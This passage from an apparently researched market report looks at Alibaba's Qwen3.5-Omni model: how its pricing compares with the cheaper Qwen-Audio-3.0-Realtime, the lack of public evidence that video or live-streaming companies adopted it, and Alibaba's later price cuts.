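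Another option came out in July, two months before the successor. *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026), an article by Zhidx (智东西), covers the release of Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, a model for spoken conversation. Its Plus version costs 5 yuan per million input tokens and 40 yuan per million output tokens, and its Flash version costs 3 and 30. At 12.5 tokens a second, an hour of speech from the Plus version would cost 1.80 yuan, less than a seventh of the price with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The model seems to lack video input, but a host that only answers comments doesn't need it.

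Alibaba was therefore already selling a cheaper model for this job when Qwen3.5-Omni's higher list prices appeared in September. A company would then choose Qwen3.5-Omni only for its video input, for a particular voice, or because it had already built software around the model.

### Evidence of use

There is no public evidence that short-video or live-streaming companies adopted Qwen3.5-Omni on a large scale. Searches in Chinese and English found no named customer, no usage figures for the model and no case study from Alibaba. The directory entry on lmlearning.cn describes suitable uses for the model but doesn't identify who uses it.

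Model Studio's record growth in the first quarter of 2026, which CnTechPost mentioned in its launch report, isn't evidence either. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni the day before the quarter ended, so the model could hardly have contributed to that growth.

The only claim of actual use is about cars, not video companies. *汽车AI语音助手多模态交互 搭载千问模型体验值得买吗* (汽车显微镜, 2026), a July post on the Chinese portal Sina, said that the model's abilities had already reached voice assistants in cars. The post looks like a buyer's guide based on launch coverage, and it repeats the launch price of less than 0.8 yuan, which may have been out of date by then.

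Some companies may use the model without disclosing it, since businesses often don't name the AI models they pay for. Alibaba's shopping sites, where merchants sell through live streams, could also be using it internally. ByteDance and Kuaishou, which run China's largest short-video apps, develop their own AI models and have less need to buy one from a competitor. Smaller platforms, marketing agencies and individual sellers seem more likely customers, and their use would be harder to see from outside.

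Alibaba still aims its omnimodal models at people who make videos. 凤凰网科技 lists music videos, translation of short dramas and commentary on full-length films among the uses of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Alibaba evidently still expects demand for this work, but it cut its price for video with sound by more than 93%, which suggests that the old list price was too high for many of these customers.
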